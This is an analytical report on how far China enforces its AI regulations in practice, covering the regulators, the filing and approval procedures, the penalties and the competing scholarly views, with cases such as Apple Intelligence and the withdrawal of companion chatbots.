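# Whether China's AI regulations are enforced in practice

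## The rules, the regulator and what enforcement would mean

China has no single law on artificial intelligence. Since 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has issued a series of binding rules, each for one kind of system: recommendation algorithms, then AI-made or AI-altered media, then chatbots and other generative AI. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's guide, lists rules on companion chatbots that took effect on 15 July 2026. It also lists a May 2026 work plan in which the government promises to speed up a comprehensive AI law but gives no date.

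Observers disagree about how much China's AI rules matter in practice. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, reported that foreign analysts often treated the rules as "meaningless pieces of paper" because the Communist Party can disregard them whenever it likes. Sheehan thought this was a mistake because the specific requirements would change how Chinese firms build and release their products. That was largely a forecast in 2023. There is now a record to test it against, but interpreting that record requires some knowledge of who enforces the rules, what firms must do to comply and what the authorities can do to a firm that doesn't.

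### The regulator and its partners

The CAC came out of the Party's propaganda system. Its predecessor was created in May 2011 as a single office to coordinate the control of online content, and laws passed between 2016 and 2021 added cybersecurity, data security and privacy to its work. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes a single institution with two names. It issues rules and fines companies under its state name, while under its Party name it is the office of a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The CAC is formally under the Party's Central Committee, outside the ordinary government ministries.

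In *Information Control 2.0*, Alsabah (2016) counted 31 provincial-level offices below the national one. Under the AI rules, a provincial office can accept or cancel a company's filing.

Outsiders see only part of this activity, so a missing penalty notice is weak evidence that the CAC did nothing. Most Chinese agencies publish their structure, their budget and a yearly report on open government, but as of 2022 the CAC published none of these. That year it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion under the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. DigiChina noted that the CAC had apparently finished reviews of two other companies without announcing anything.

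CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* names the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the lead authority for both rulemaking and enforcement. The CAC also runs the time-limited Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, each against a named kind of online problem. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes how several other bodies share the work. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pursues AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and cybercrime. The market regulator deals with algorithmic price discrimination and misleading claims about AI products. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and also helps to write its technical standards. The broadcasting regulator is involved where the rules cover audio and video.

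### Three sets of rules and a labelling regime

The rules on recommendation algorithms, here called the Algorithm Provisions, have applied since 1 March 2022. They cover any online service in mainland China that uses algorithms to generate, recommend, rank, filter or dispatch information for users, including news feeds, short video, search, shopping and delivery apps. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) provides the full text, which combines political and consumer aims. Platforms must promote "mainstream value orientations" and keep out prohibited information. They must also tell users when an algorithm is at work and let them switch off personalisation. They may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, or steer minors into addiction. Companies that dispatch workers must protect those workers'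 pay and rest.

Some services must also submit an algorithm filing, which includes details of the algorithm and a self-assessment, to the CAC within ten working days of launch. If the materials are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to accept the filing. On paper, this filing comes after the product is running, unlike the separate, harder procedure the authorities later created for generative AI.

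Regulators can warn or publicly criticize a firm that fails to file, explain its algorithm or offer the off switch, and order it to correct the fault. If the firm refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,500 to US$15,000). The duties on unfair pricing, gig workers' rights, the protection of minors and the promotion of mainstream values have no fine of their own, and Article 32 refers officials to other applicable laws and rules.

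The Deep Synthesis Provisions followed on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for using AI to make or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and the rules bind the companies that offer such tools, the firms that supply the underlying technology, and the users. According to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a translation in an archive of AI laws, providers must check users' real identities, review users' inputs and the resulting output, and label output that could mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, they must prompt the user to get the consent of the person concerned. App stores must check whether a deep synthesis service has done its filing and assessment, and refuse or remove it if it breaks the rules. The provisions set no fines. Officials can demand that a service with larger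 security risks suspend updates or stop registering new users, and otherwise they punish breaches under other laws.

Generative AI has had its own rules, the Interim Measures, since 15 August 2023. Seven bodies issued them jointly, and Sheehan notes that they are much less restrictive than the April draft. They apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, including those that other businesses access through a programming interface. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", train on data and models from lawful sources, and take steps against discrimination. When they find illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) again shows no fine. Officials apply other laws first. If those don't cover the violation, officials may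 warn or criticise the provider or order a correction, and then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a service based abroad doesn't comply, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

All three texts touch on labelling, and the Labelling Measures of 7 March 2025, in force since 1 September 2025, set out the detail. *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Mok, 2025) lists the issuing bodies as the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (Inside Privacy, 2025) explains that the Measures implement the labelling duties of the earlier rules and were issued alongside a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025.

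Services must add a label to AI-generated content that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must then check uploads. If the metadata shows that content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If only the uploader declares it, the notice says the content may be AI-generated, and if the platform itself detects traces of AI, the notice says it is suspected to be. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) shows a sizeable exception. A provider may leave out the visible label at a user's request if the service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling the content and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. Penalties again come from other laws.

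### Which services must file, and which are exempt

The heaviest procedural duties fall on services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" (public-opinion services). All three sets of rules require them to file with the CAC and complete a security assessment, a review of content and other risks. None of the three texts defines the phrase. The wording plainly covers a social network, but it is less clear whether it covers a homework helper or a shopping assistant, so the regulator has considerable room to decide who has broken the rules by not filing.

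The Deep Synthesis Provisions add a narrower security assessment requirement that does not depend on public opinion. Anyone who supplies tools for generating or editing faces, voices or other biometric information must do the assessment or hire a professional body to do it.

The main exemption, in Article 2 of the Interim Measures, covers companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can train a model, and a bank can give its staff an internal chatbot, without going through the filing. In their overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, also read the exemption as covering research and internal use. It is narrower than it looks, because "the public" is interpreted very widely, according to DLA Piper. Privacy and cybersecurity law still apply to exempt organisations.

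### What the authorities can do to a firm

The AI rules rely on other laws for most of their penalties, so the sanctions are spread over several texts. The most important of these other laws is the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026. The table combines the powers in the AI rules with those in the Cybersecurity Law, using the figures in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

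| Measure | When officials can use it | Fine on the firm (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Summons of the firm's head, with a duty to correct the fault | Relatively significant security risk, or an incident | None |
| Warning, public criticism, order to correct | Ordinary breach of the AI rules | None |
| Suspension of updates, new registrations or the service; removal from app stores | Depends on the rule: refusal to correct, grave cases, larger security risks, missing filings | None in itself |
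| Fine under the Algorithm Provisions | Refusal to correct, or grave circumstances | 10,000–100,000 |
| Fine under the Cybersecurity Law for failing to stop prohibited content | Ordinary breach | 50,000–500,000 |
| The same, with possible closure of the app or loss of licence | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000–2 million |
| The same, with suspension, closure or loss of licence | "Exceptionally severe" impact or consequences | 2 million–10 million |

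In the top tier the responsible managers also face personal fines of 200,000 to 1 million yuan.

CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment* describes maximum fines rising from hundreds of thousands of yuan to millions, after years in which many saw the penalties as too weak to deter violations. The new ceiling of 10 million yuan is a hundred times the largest fine in the Algorithm Provisions, but fines for content violations that are merely serious are capped at 2 million. The law attaches its top fines to prohibited content and to failures of network security, such as the loss of a critical system's main functions. Its penalty chapter doesn't mention algorithm filing, AI labels or training data. The new article on AI directs the state to support research and strengthen oversight, but places no duty on companies. The amendment therefore raised the penalty for letting a chatbot spread banned material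 far more clearly than the penalty for skipping a filing.

The law limits the fines that the CAC can set in its own rules, so their small size is not evidence that the CAC wanted to be lenient. Under Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), a ministry-level rule on a matter that no higher law covers can create only warnings, public criticism and fines below a cap that the State Council sets. Larger penalties require a statute, and where one exists they can be very large. The DiDi fine was roughly 800 times the new cybersecurity ceiling.

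Under the same law, officials in every agency must waive the penalty for a minor breach that the offender corrects in time and that does no harm, and they may waive it for a first breach with slight harm. The amended Cybersecurity Law expressly refers to these provisions, which the law firm HSF Kramer reads as a legal basis for discretionary enforcement. The penalty law does not list a summons as a punishment, so if a company answers one, fixes the problem and faces no further action, the regulator's intervention may never show up in a count of penalties.

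Since 1 August 2025 the CAC has had written benchmarks for using this discretion. MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025) reports five tiers, from no penalty to an aggravated one, with conditions for each. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted regulations* gives the stated aim as standardising how the CAC's offices decide. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the breaches that call for heavier punishment include serious harm to the security of online content, networks or data, and serious violations of the rules on personal information and minors.

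### Four questions inside one word

Someone who asks whether China enforces these rules may be asking any of four things:

1. Do firms change what they do because of the rules?
2. Do the authorities punish breaches?
3. Do they treat like cases alike?
4. Do they enforce all the duties, or only some?

The answers to these four questions can differ. A company that filters its chatbot heavily to get through a filing has changed its conduct without being punished. A long list of fines shows that regulators punish breaches, but gives little indication of how often unless one also knows how many breaches went unpunished. Regulators could punish political content often and consistently while almost entirely neglecting the rule on unfair pricing. Fairness between firms is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because it requires comparing two similar breaches and the reasons for both decisions,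 and the CAC often does not disclose its reasons.

The three main positions in the debate differ partly in which of these questions they put first. Some people hold that the rules bind. They say firms reshape their products because a public-opinion service needs approval before launch, so a short or uneven list of punishments, or a heavy focus on content, does little to weaken their case. Others see leniency. They say that firms adapt where it costs them little, that officials usually answer a breach with a correction order or nothing, and that officials are most patient over the companies and duties that matter most to growth. A third group sees selective enforcement. They say firms change and officials punish mainly on sensitive matters and during campaigns, so similar breaches end differently depending on topic and timing, and whole groups of duties, such as those owed to workers and consumers,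 get little attention.

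## The case that the rules bind because services need approval before launch

If a company cannot open a chatbot to the public until officials accept its filing, officials can shape the product without fining anyone. The rules do not clearly give officials that power, because the Interim Measures rely on the Algorithm Provisions' filing requirement, which, as written, applies after launch. Whether China licenses generative AI therefore depends on how officials use the filings.

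### Registration or licence

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, argued that the registry began to work more like a licensing regime for generative AI in 2023. Chinese authorities keep registries of everything from construction projects to published books, and most only create a record. With generative AI, Sheehan wrote, regulators did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security.

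The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues more broadly that Beijing goes easy on AI firms to help them grow, came close to denying that services need approval before launch. Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch.

Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, compared the two readings in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and tried to settle which was right. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the filing process. They described two parallel procedures. The older algorithm filing is fairly easy and largely a formality. The generative AI filing is much harder, and officials test the model, sometimes over several rounds. Companies usually start with the algorithm filing,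 and for some products it is the only one they make.

Zhang's account fits the algorithm filing, and Sheehan's fits the process for a chatbot offered to the general public, which matters most here. The local offices in Zhang's account do not by themselves indicate leniency. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies submit the algorithm filing to the central CAC and the generative AI filing to the provincial CAC, so the harder filing is handled locally.

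The interviews are weak evidence about China as a whole. The lawyers contradicted each other on several details, and people who sell help with filings have some reason to call the process difficult. The lawyers also said the procedure kept changing, so one company's experience might not match another's three months later.

### How a generative AI filing works

Bit Wise's account gives roughly this sequence:

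1. The company completes the algorithm filing. The lawyers disagreed about whether it then starts the generative AI filing itself or waits for the CAC to ask for one.
2. It submits its documents, including a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates test accounts so that the provincial CAC office can try the model before the public does. Some lawyers said that the CAC hands this testing to outside agencies.
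4. If the answers don't satisfy the officials, the company retunes the model and they test it again.
5. After acceptance, the provincial office announces the filing on its WeChat account, and the central CAC periodically adds it to a national list.

Once a generative AI service is live, it must show the name of its model and its filing number, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

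Early on, Sheehan writes, companies and regulators worked out informally whether a model was safe enough. In October 2023 a standards body drafted specific tests, one of which required acceptable output for over 90 percent of sensitive prompts. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025 and keeps the 90 percent mark. Its main thresholds are these:

| What the company checks | Minimum size | Passing mark |
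|---|---|---|
| Training data, sampled by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, sampled with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 terms | None |
| General test questions | 2,000 in the bank | 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 in the bank | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 in the bank | At most 5% refused |

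The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything related to politics. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content contrary to Core Socialist Values, such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations such as infringement of intellectual property, harm to individuals' rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in services that need accuracy, such as medical ones. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it has force because firms need the filing. Nobody has published what the officials themselves ask in step 3, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security comes first.

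Application registration is a lighter route for a product that calls an already filed model through an API. Local offices handle these registrations, as Digital Policy Alert notes, and the product must display its registration number.

*China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three for a product that deploys an existing one. In February 2026, officials in Beijing put their average at two months and credited one-on-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is a real delay in a market where firms release new models every few months, but it is hardly ruinous. Companies that learned the procedure early may also have gained from it. Qian found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax, which have since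 listed in Hong Kong, filed models nearly a year before other start-ups, and attributes this to technical readiness and regulatory savvy.

### What the filing counts can show

The CAC publishes running totals. The table's figures for August 2024 come from Bit Wise, those for the end of 2024 from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, those for March 2025 from China Daily, and those for the end of 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The February 2026 figures also come from Digital Policy Alert. The last row adds the 72 services and 49 applications for March and April listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

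| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of March 2025 | 346 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

Companies are clearly using the procedure, with 238 services completing it in 2024 and 446 in 2025. But these counts can't give a refusal rate, because the CAC publishes only the successes. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that it isn't really possible to fail. A company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. Models without a completed filing weren't necessarily refused, either. The Chinese outlet 36Kr estimated that there were 305 Chinese models in May 2024 and that about 45 percent had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have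 planned a public launch. The long list of successes is therefore consistent with both strict review of persistent applicants and lax review.

Some sources give larger totals that combine the two procedures. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, but generative AI filings and application registrations together came to only 1,183 at the end of that year. Most of the 6,000 are therefore presumably algorithm filings under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which are the easier of the two to complete.

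Local governments further inflate the number of filings by paying firms for them. Dozens of cities offer one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about US$71,500 to US$715,000) per filing, according to Qian. The reward may offset much of some firms' compliance costs, and it gives them a reason to file models they might not have filed otherwise.

Filing matters only if someone checks for it, and app stores do some of the checking. According to a July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, Huawei had added a dedicated check of generative AI filings and labels to its app store's review. The digest also lists failure to file or register among the targets of the first phase of a Qinglang campaign that began in April 2026.

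### Apple's two-year wait

Apple is the best-known company to have waited for approval. It released the first features of Apple Intelligence, its AI tools for phones and computers, with iOS 18.1 in 2024, but not in mainland China. That November a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign firms faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local ones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Device makers that used already approved Chinese models could expect a simple process.

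At the end of March 2026, some Chinese users briefly found Apple's AI features on their iPhones. Apple blamed a software glitch, withdrew them and said the launch would depend on regulatory approval, City News Service reported. On 15 July, the CAC announced that seven on-phone AI services had completed the filing, from Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Caixin Global's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes this as the first time the regulator had cleared models made specifically for smartphones.

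Apple still needed network access permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on its phones, which it received in October, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). A test version for developers followed on 4 November. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) lists writing tools, live translation, photo editing and email summaries among the test version's features, with Alibaba's Qwen model built into Siri. The test version lacks the newer Siri AI. On 2 December the public release was still scheduled for that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

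The need for approval also seems to have affected the design. TechNode reported that code in an earlier test version of iOS 27 referred to a required "security mechanism" from a local company, which the phone would download and update automatically.

Apple, one of the world's richest companies, thus kept a flagship feature out of a huge market for two years without any regulator having to publish a penalty. It is less clear how much of the delay the generative AI filing caused, because Apple also had to find Chinese partners, obtain a permit from a second ministry, and deal with obstacles that Chinese start-ups don't face. The case shows that the authorities can hold back a launch, but it is weak evidence of how long they usually do so.

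### Products that firms changed or withdrew

In July 2022, an engineering manager at a Chinese food delivery platform told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top engineering priority around the time the government ordered platforms to protect couriers. Meituan, one of the two companies that dominate the market, stated in its algorithm filing that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan did not establish whether couriers' work improved much, and anecdotal evidence suggested that it was still gruelling and precarious.

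The clearest recent case concerns AI companions, chatbots with a fixed personality that people talk to as friends, partners or dead relatives. The rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, but not tools such as customer service bots, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The news site Forkast lists the main duties. Providers must prompt users to take a break after two hours and may not offer virtual companions to anyone under 18. Providers with more than 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must also complete a security assessment and arrange for staff to take over when a user talks of self-harm.

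The largest platforms withdrew their features before the deadline or on the day:

- Tencent's Yuanbao removed its companion chatbots on 30 June, according to Maynard, in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*.
- Alibaba's Qwen scheduled the end of human-like and user-created agents for 10 July and of its wider agent functions for 15 July. Users lost their settings and past conversations.
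- ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, took its custom agents offline on 15 July and gave users until 15 October to retrieve their data.

*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the dates of the Alibaba and ByteDance shutdowns. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", but Stanciuc reports that Chinese state media attributed the shutdowns to compliance. Caixin Global's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) also reports that the rules prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to act. Some users were distraught, including one woman who told Fortune (2026) that losing her AI boyfriend felt like being "forced to be separated by our parents".

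This is stronger evidence than the filing counts, because the companies gave up features that people visibly wanted, and did so before they could be fined under the new rules. But as Maynard points out, the platforms removed companions and kept agents that carry out tasks, so the retreat was narrower than headlines about the end of AI agents suggested. ByteDance also sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a separate and more restricted companion app. The rules seem not to have ended ByteDance's companion business but to have moved it out of the company's main product, where every duty would have applied at enormous scale.

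### What the approval step does not reach

Much AI development doesn't require the generative AI filing because research and internal use are exempt, and Qian notes that overseas operations fall outside it too. It is less clear whether products meant only for companies are exempt. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes treat them as public-facing. Bit Wise expected some developers to concentrate on business customers, or to launch abroad while they waited for approval at home.

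The largest gap in the approval requirement involves open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers must file if they offer a service to the public, so one that only uploads its parameters does not obviously need approval, though a company that builds a public chatbot on them does. DeepSeek publishes its models and also runs its own chatbot, which is on the CAC's list of filed services.

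DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the parameters spread immediately. Qian found a surge in newly registered deployments about three months later and in newly developed models about six months later. Given how long reviews take, this timing is consistent with companies rushing to build on R1 or compete with it, then waiting for approval. The authorities thus kept control over which services the Chinese public could use, but they had no comparable control over who could obtain the model, in China or elsewhere. Anyone running a downloaded copy can also remove the filters that a filed service must keep.

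The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026 does not close this gap, because it is non-binding guidance and cannot create penalties. Officials can still act against open material that breaks other rules. They took down nine open-source datasets in the first phase of the 2026 campaign, according to Merits & Tree's digest.

New versions of a filed model are another weak point. The Interim Measures refer to procedures for changing a filing, but Qian found that the lists track families of models and that updates generally don't show up. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, although R1 was the model that made the company famous. Regulators may still look at new versions in private. Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch, much like its dealings with ordinary online platforms. If so, that relationship is what constrains a company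 after its first filing, and outsiders can't see how much the CAC demands.

It is also unclear whether every province examines models equally hard. Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that they only pass the documents to Beijing. Bit Wise guessed that practice varies by province. Local governments have an incentive to move quickly, because they cite the number of filed models as a measure of innovation. The city of Beijing, which had 216 filed models by February 2026, advertises how quickly it gets companies through the process.

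## The case that enforcement is lenient because growth comes first

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang argued that the Interim Measures and local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". In her view, they are mainly useful for signalling to companies, investors and officials that the leadership wants the industry to grow. A city that advertises fast approvals largely fits this account.

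In Zhang's account, the state controls information strictly but treats the AI industry leniently in most other respects. Evidence that chatbots censor political topics is therefore consistent with the theory, while damaging action against major AI firms over privacy, copyright or safety would count against it.

### How a rule can help the industry it regulates

Zhang borrows the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that a law can change what people do even without the threat of punishment, because it shows them what others expect and they can coordinate around it. Zhang thinks this matters especially in China, where officials answer to their superiors and watch closely for changes in what the leadership wants. People also draw conclusions from what lawmakers leave out. A 2015 draft law would have tightened control over the offshore structures through which Chinese internet firms raise foreign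 capital. The final 2019 law did not mention these structures, and many investors concluded that the government meant to tolerate them.

Zhang reads the Interim Measures the same way. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version, including the planning commission, the science ministry and the industry ministry, all of which promote AI. To Zhang, this meant that officials who favoured growth had gained the advantage. The final text also encourages companies and universities to work together and share computing power. In 2024, at least 17 city governments reportedly promised start-ups vouchers to help pay for computing.

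The Chinese state had several reasons to enforce its AI rules leniently. It invests in AI companies, supplies some of them with data and buys their products. By 2023 it also faced American restrictions on advanced chips, a slumping economy and youth unemployment above 20 percent.

Zhang's evidence about enforcement itself is thinner. Two weeks after the Measures took effect, 11 firms, including Baidu and SenseTime, got permission to launch their services. By early 2024, Zhang wrote, nobody had used the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI firm accountable for an infringement. But the Measures had been in force for only about half a year, and a regulator in any country might have taken little enforcement action by then.

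Zhang also cited a November 2023 ruling in which the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user's copyright in an image generated with Stable Diffusion. The presiding judge said that recognising copyright in such images would encourage people to use AI for creative work. The ruling was good for the industry, but it didn't settle what an AI provider owes people its product harms.

Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, predicted that courts as well as agencies would be lenient. An opinion from the Supreme People's Court partly bears this out. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault. However, the official commentary says that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard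 is stricter for AI in physical form, such as robots.

The Measures are only a weak commitment to leniency because they are interim, and Zhang expected Beijing to act decisively once an AI danger became obvious. She feared that by then it might be too late to reverse the damage. In January 2026 she told a university interviewer that she was "cautiously optimistic" about managing AI's risks through careful regulation, as Hardesty (2026) reports in *From TikTok to tech policy*. She was speaking about AI rules in general and did not revise her account of China.

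### Were Chinese developers more tightly regulated than American ones?

In June 2023, between the draft and the final Measures, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) argued nearly the opposite in *Foreign Affairs*. Responding to Americans who warned that US regulation would hand China the lead, it argued that Chinese developers already faced a far more stringent environment than American ones.

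Much of their evidence was about censorship. Developers had only crude ways to stop a model from discussing particular subjects, so a company that feared punishment had to accept a less useful chatbot. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not count to ten, because that would include eight and nine, an allusion to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The essay also criticised the April draft of the Interim Measures, which would have required developers to verify that their training data and their models' output were true.

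Zhang replied that the final text had dropped the worst of these clauses. Zhang also compared China with Europe, where firms faced large fines under several laws, and with the United States, where firms faced private lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation even though Washington regulated them lightly.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both say that control of political content is strict. Toner, Xiao and Ding looked mainly at what the Chinese state demanded, while Zhang also considered the cost of being sued. The essay assessed a draft that officials rewrote within about six weeks, so its point about accuracy was fair at the time but soon out of date.

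The essay's view of China's technical prospects has held up less well. It reported that Chinese researchers thought their language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Less than two years later, DeepSeek's R1 was comparable to the most advanced American models, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025).

R1 is good evidence that the rules did not keep Chinese laboratories from the frontier, but it does little to show that officials enforce them leniently. The Interim Measures exempt research, so laboratories can progress quickly even under a strict rule about launches.

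The rules are more likely to limit which AI tools Chinese users can get and how widely businesses adopt them. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding, who co-wrote the Foreign Affairs essay, argued that China is weaker at spreading AI through its economy than at inventing it, and included regulatory obstacles in the evidence. By that measure, the essay's claim about a restrictive environment could still be right despite the failure of its technical outlook.

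### What officials took out of the 2023 draft

DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes the generative AI rules as significantly revised between the draft and the final text. Most of the comparison below follows Zhang, who went through the two versions article by article. The row on fines comes from Article 20 of the draft and Article 21 of the final text.

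| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development as well as public services | Only services offered to the mainland public |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for public-opinion services |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee truth, accuracy and objectivity | Provider must take measures to improve these qualities |
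| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for unethical use | Warnings or limits also possible, and only for illegal use |
| Fine for refusing to correct a breach | 10,000–100,000 yuan | None |

Singer and Sheehan credit these changes to Chinese scholars, who held roundtables and published specific amendments, and to quiet lobbying by companies such as Baidu.

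Removing such a small fine made no difference to Baidu, but the three-month deadline could have been very expensive because retraining a large model costs so much. The changes to the accuracy clauses mattered most. Singer and Sheehan call the draft's standard for data and output effectively impossible to meet, and if every developer is in breach, officials can punish whichever one they like. The final version asks for reasonable effort, which a careful company can show. The softer wording may therefore have made regular enforcement easier.

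It predicted softer enforcement only in part. Zhang found that nobody had used the rules against an infringing firm, which fits the retreat on accuracy and copyright. Officials gave up much less on political content. Singer and Sheehan describe the security tests drafted by a standards body that autumn as clearer but still highly burdensome. Specialised CAC teams also audited how models answered politically sensitive questions.

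The 2026 rules on AI companions provide a second comparison. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) warned that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. The final version softened several requirements but strengthened the protection of children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The largest platforms still withdrew their companions, perhaps because of the stricter child protections. Whatever the reason, a company that looked only at the overall softening of the rules would not have predicted the withdrawals.

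### From crackdown to easing

Zhang's examples from China's consumer internet industry follow a sequence of laxity, crackdown and relaxation. In the early years, regulators rarely reviewed the industry's mergers and imposed penalties too small to deter anyone. The crackdown began in November 2020, when financial regulators published draft rules on small online loans. The next day, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology firm. Draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms followed about a week later. Regulators of banking, data, education and other fields then took harsh action.

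Zhang attributes the speed to how officials respond to signals from above. Each agency wants to show loyalty, so a new rule from one prompts the others to act. The crackdown wiped more than US$1 trillion off the value of major technology firms. By September 2023, with the economy in trouble, the CAC was proposing to drop security assessments for most transfers of data abroad.

Singer and Sheehan find a similar cycle in AI policy, and they say more about what drives it. They argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind:

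- **2017 to early 2020:** The state invested heavily in AI and barely regulated it.
- **2020 to late 2022:** Leaders believed that China had largely caught up with the United States, and growth reached 8.4 percent in 2021. The CAC wrote the Algorithm Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions in this period.
- **Late 2022 to early 2025:** ChatGPT exposed a gap just as growth fell to 3.1 percent. The Interim Measures date from this period.
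- **Since early 2025:** DeepSeek restored technological confidence, but the economy stayed weak.

The theory gives no clear forecast for the current period because its two drivers point in opposite directions. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control in the Labelling Measures and in reports that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports, but they left open how far the tightening would go.

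They also suggest a reason for the easing after 2022 that has little to do with growth. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches far fewer people than a viral post. If officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, they could relax a little without putting the economy ahead of control.

Enforcement did tighten in 2026, mainly because of labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026) reports that in April the CAC had local offices summon three ByteDance services over missing or inadequate labels.

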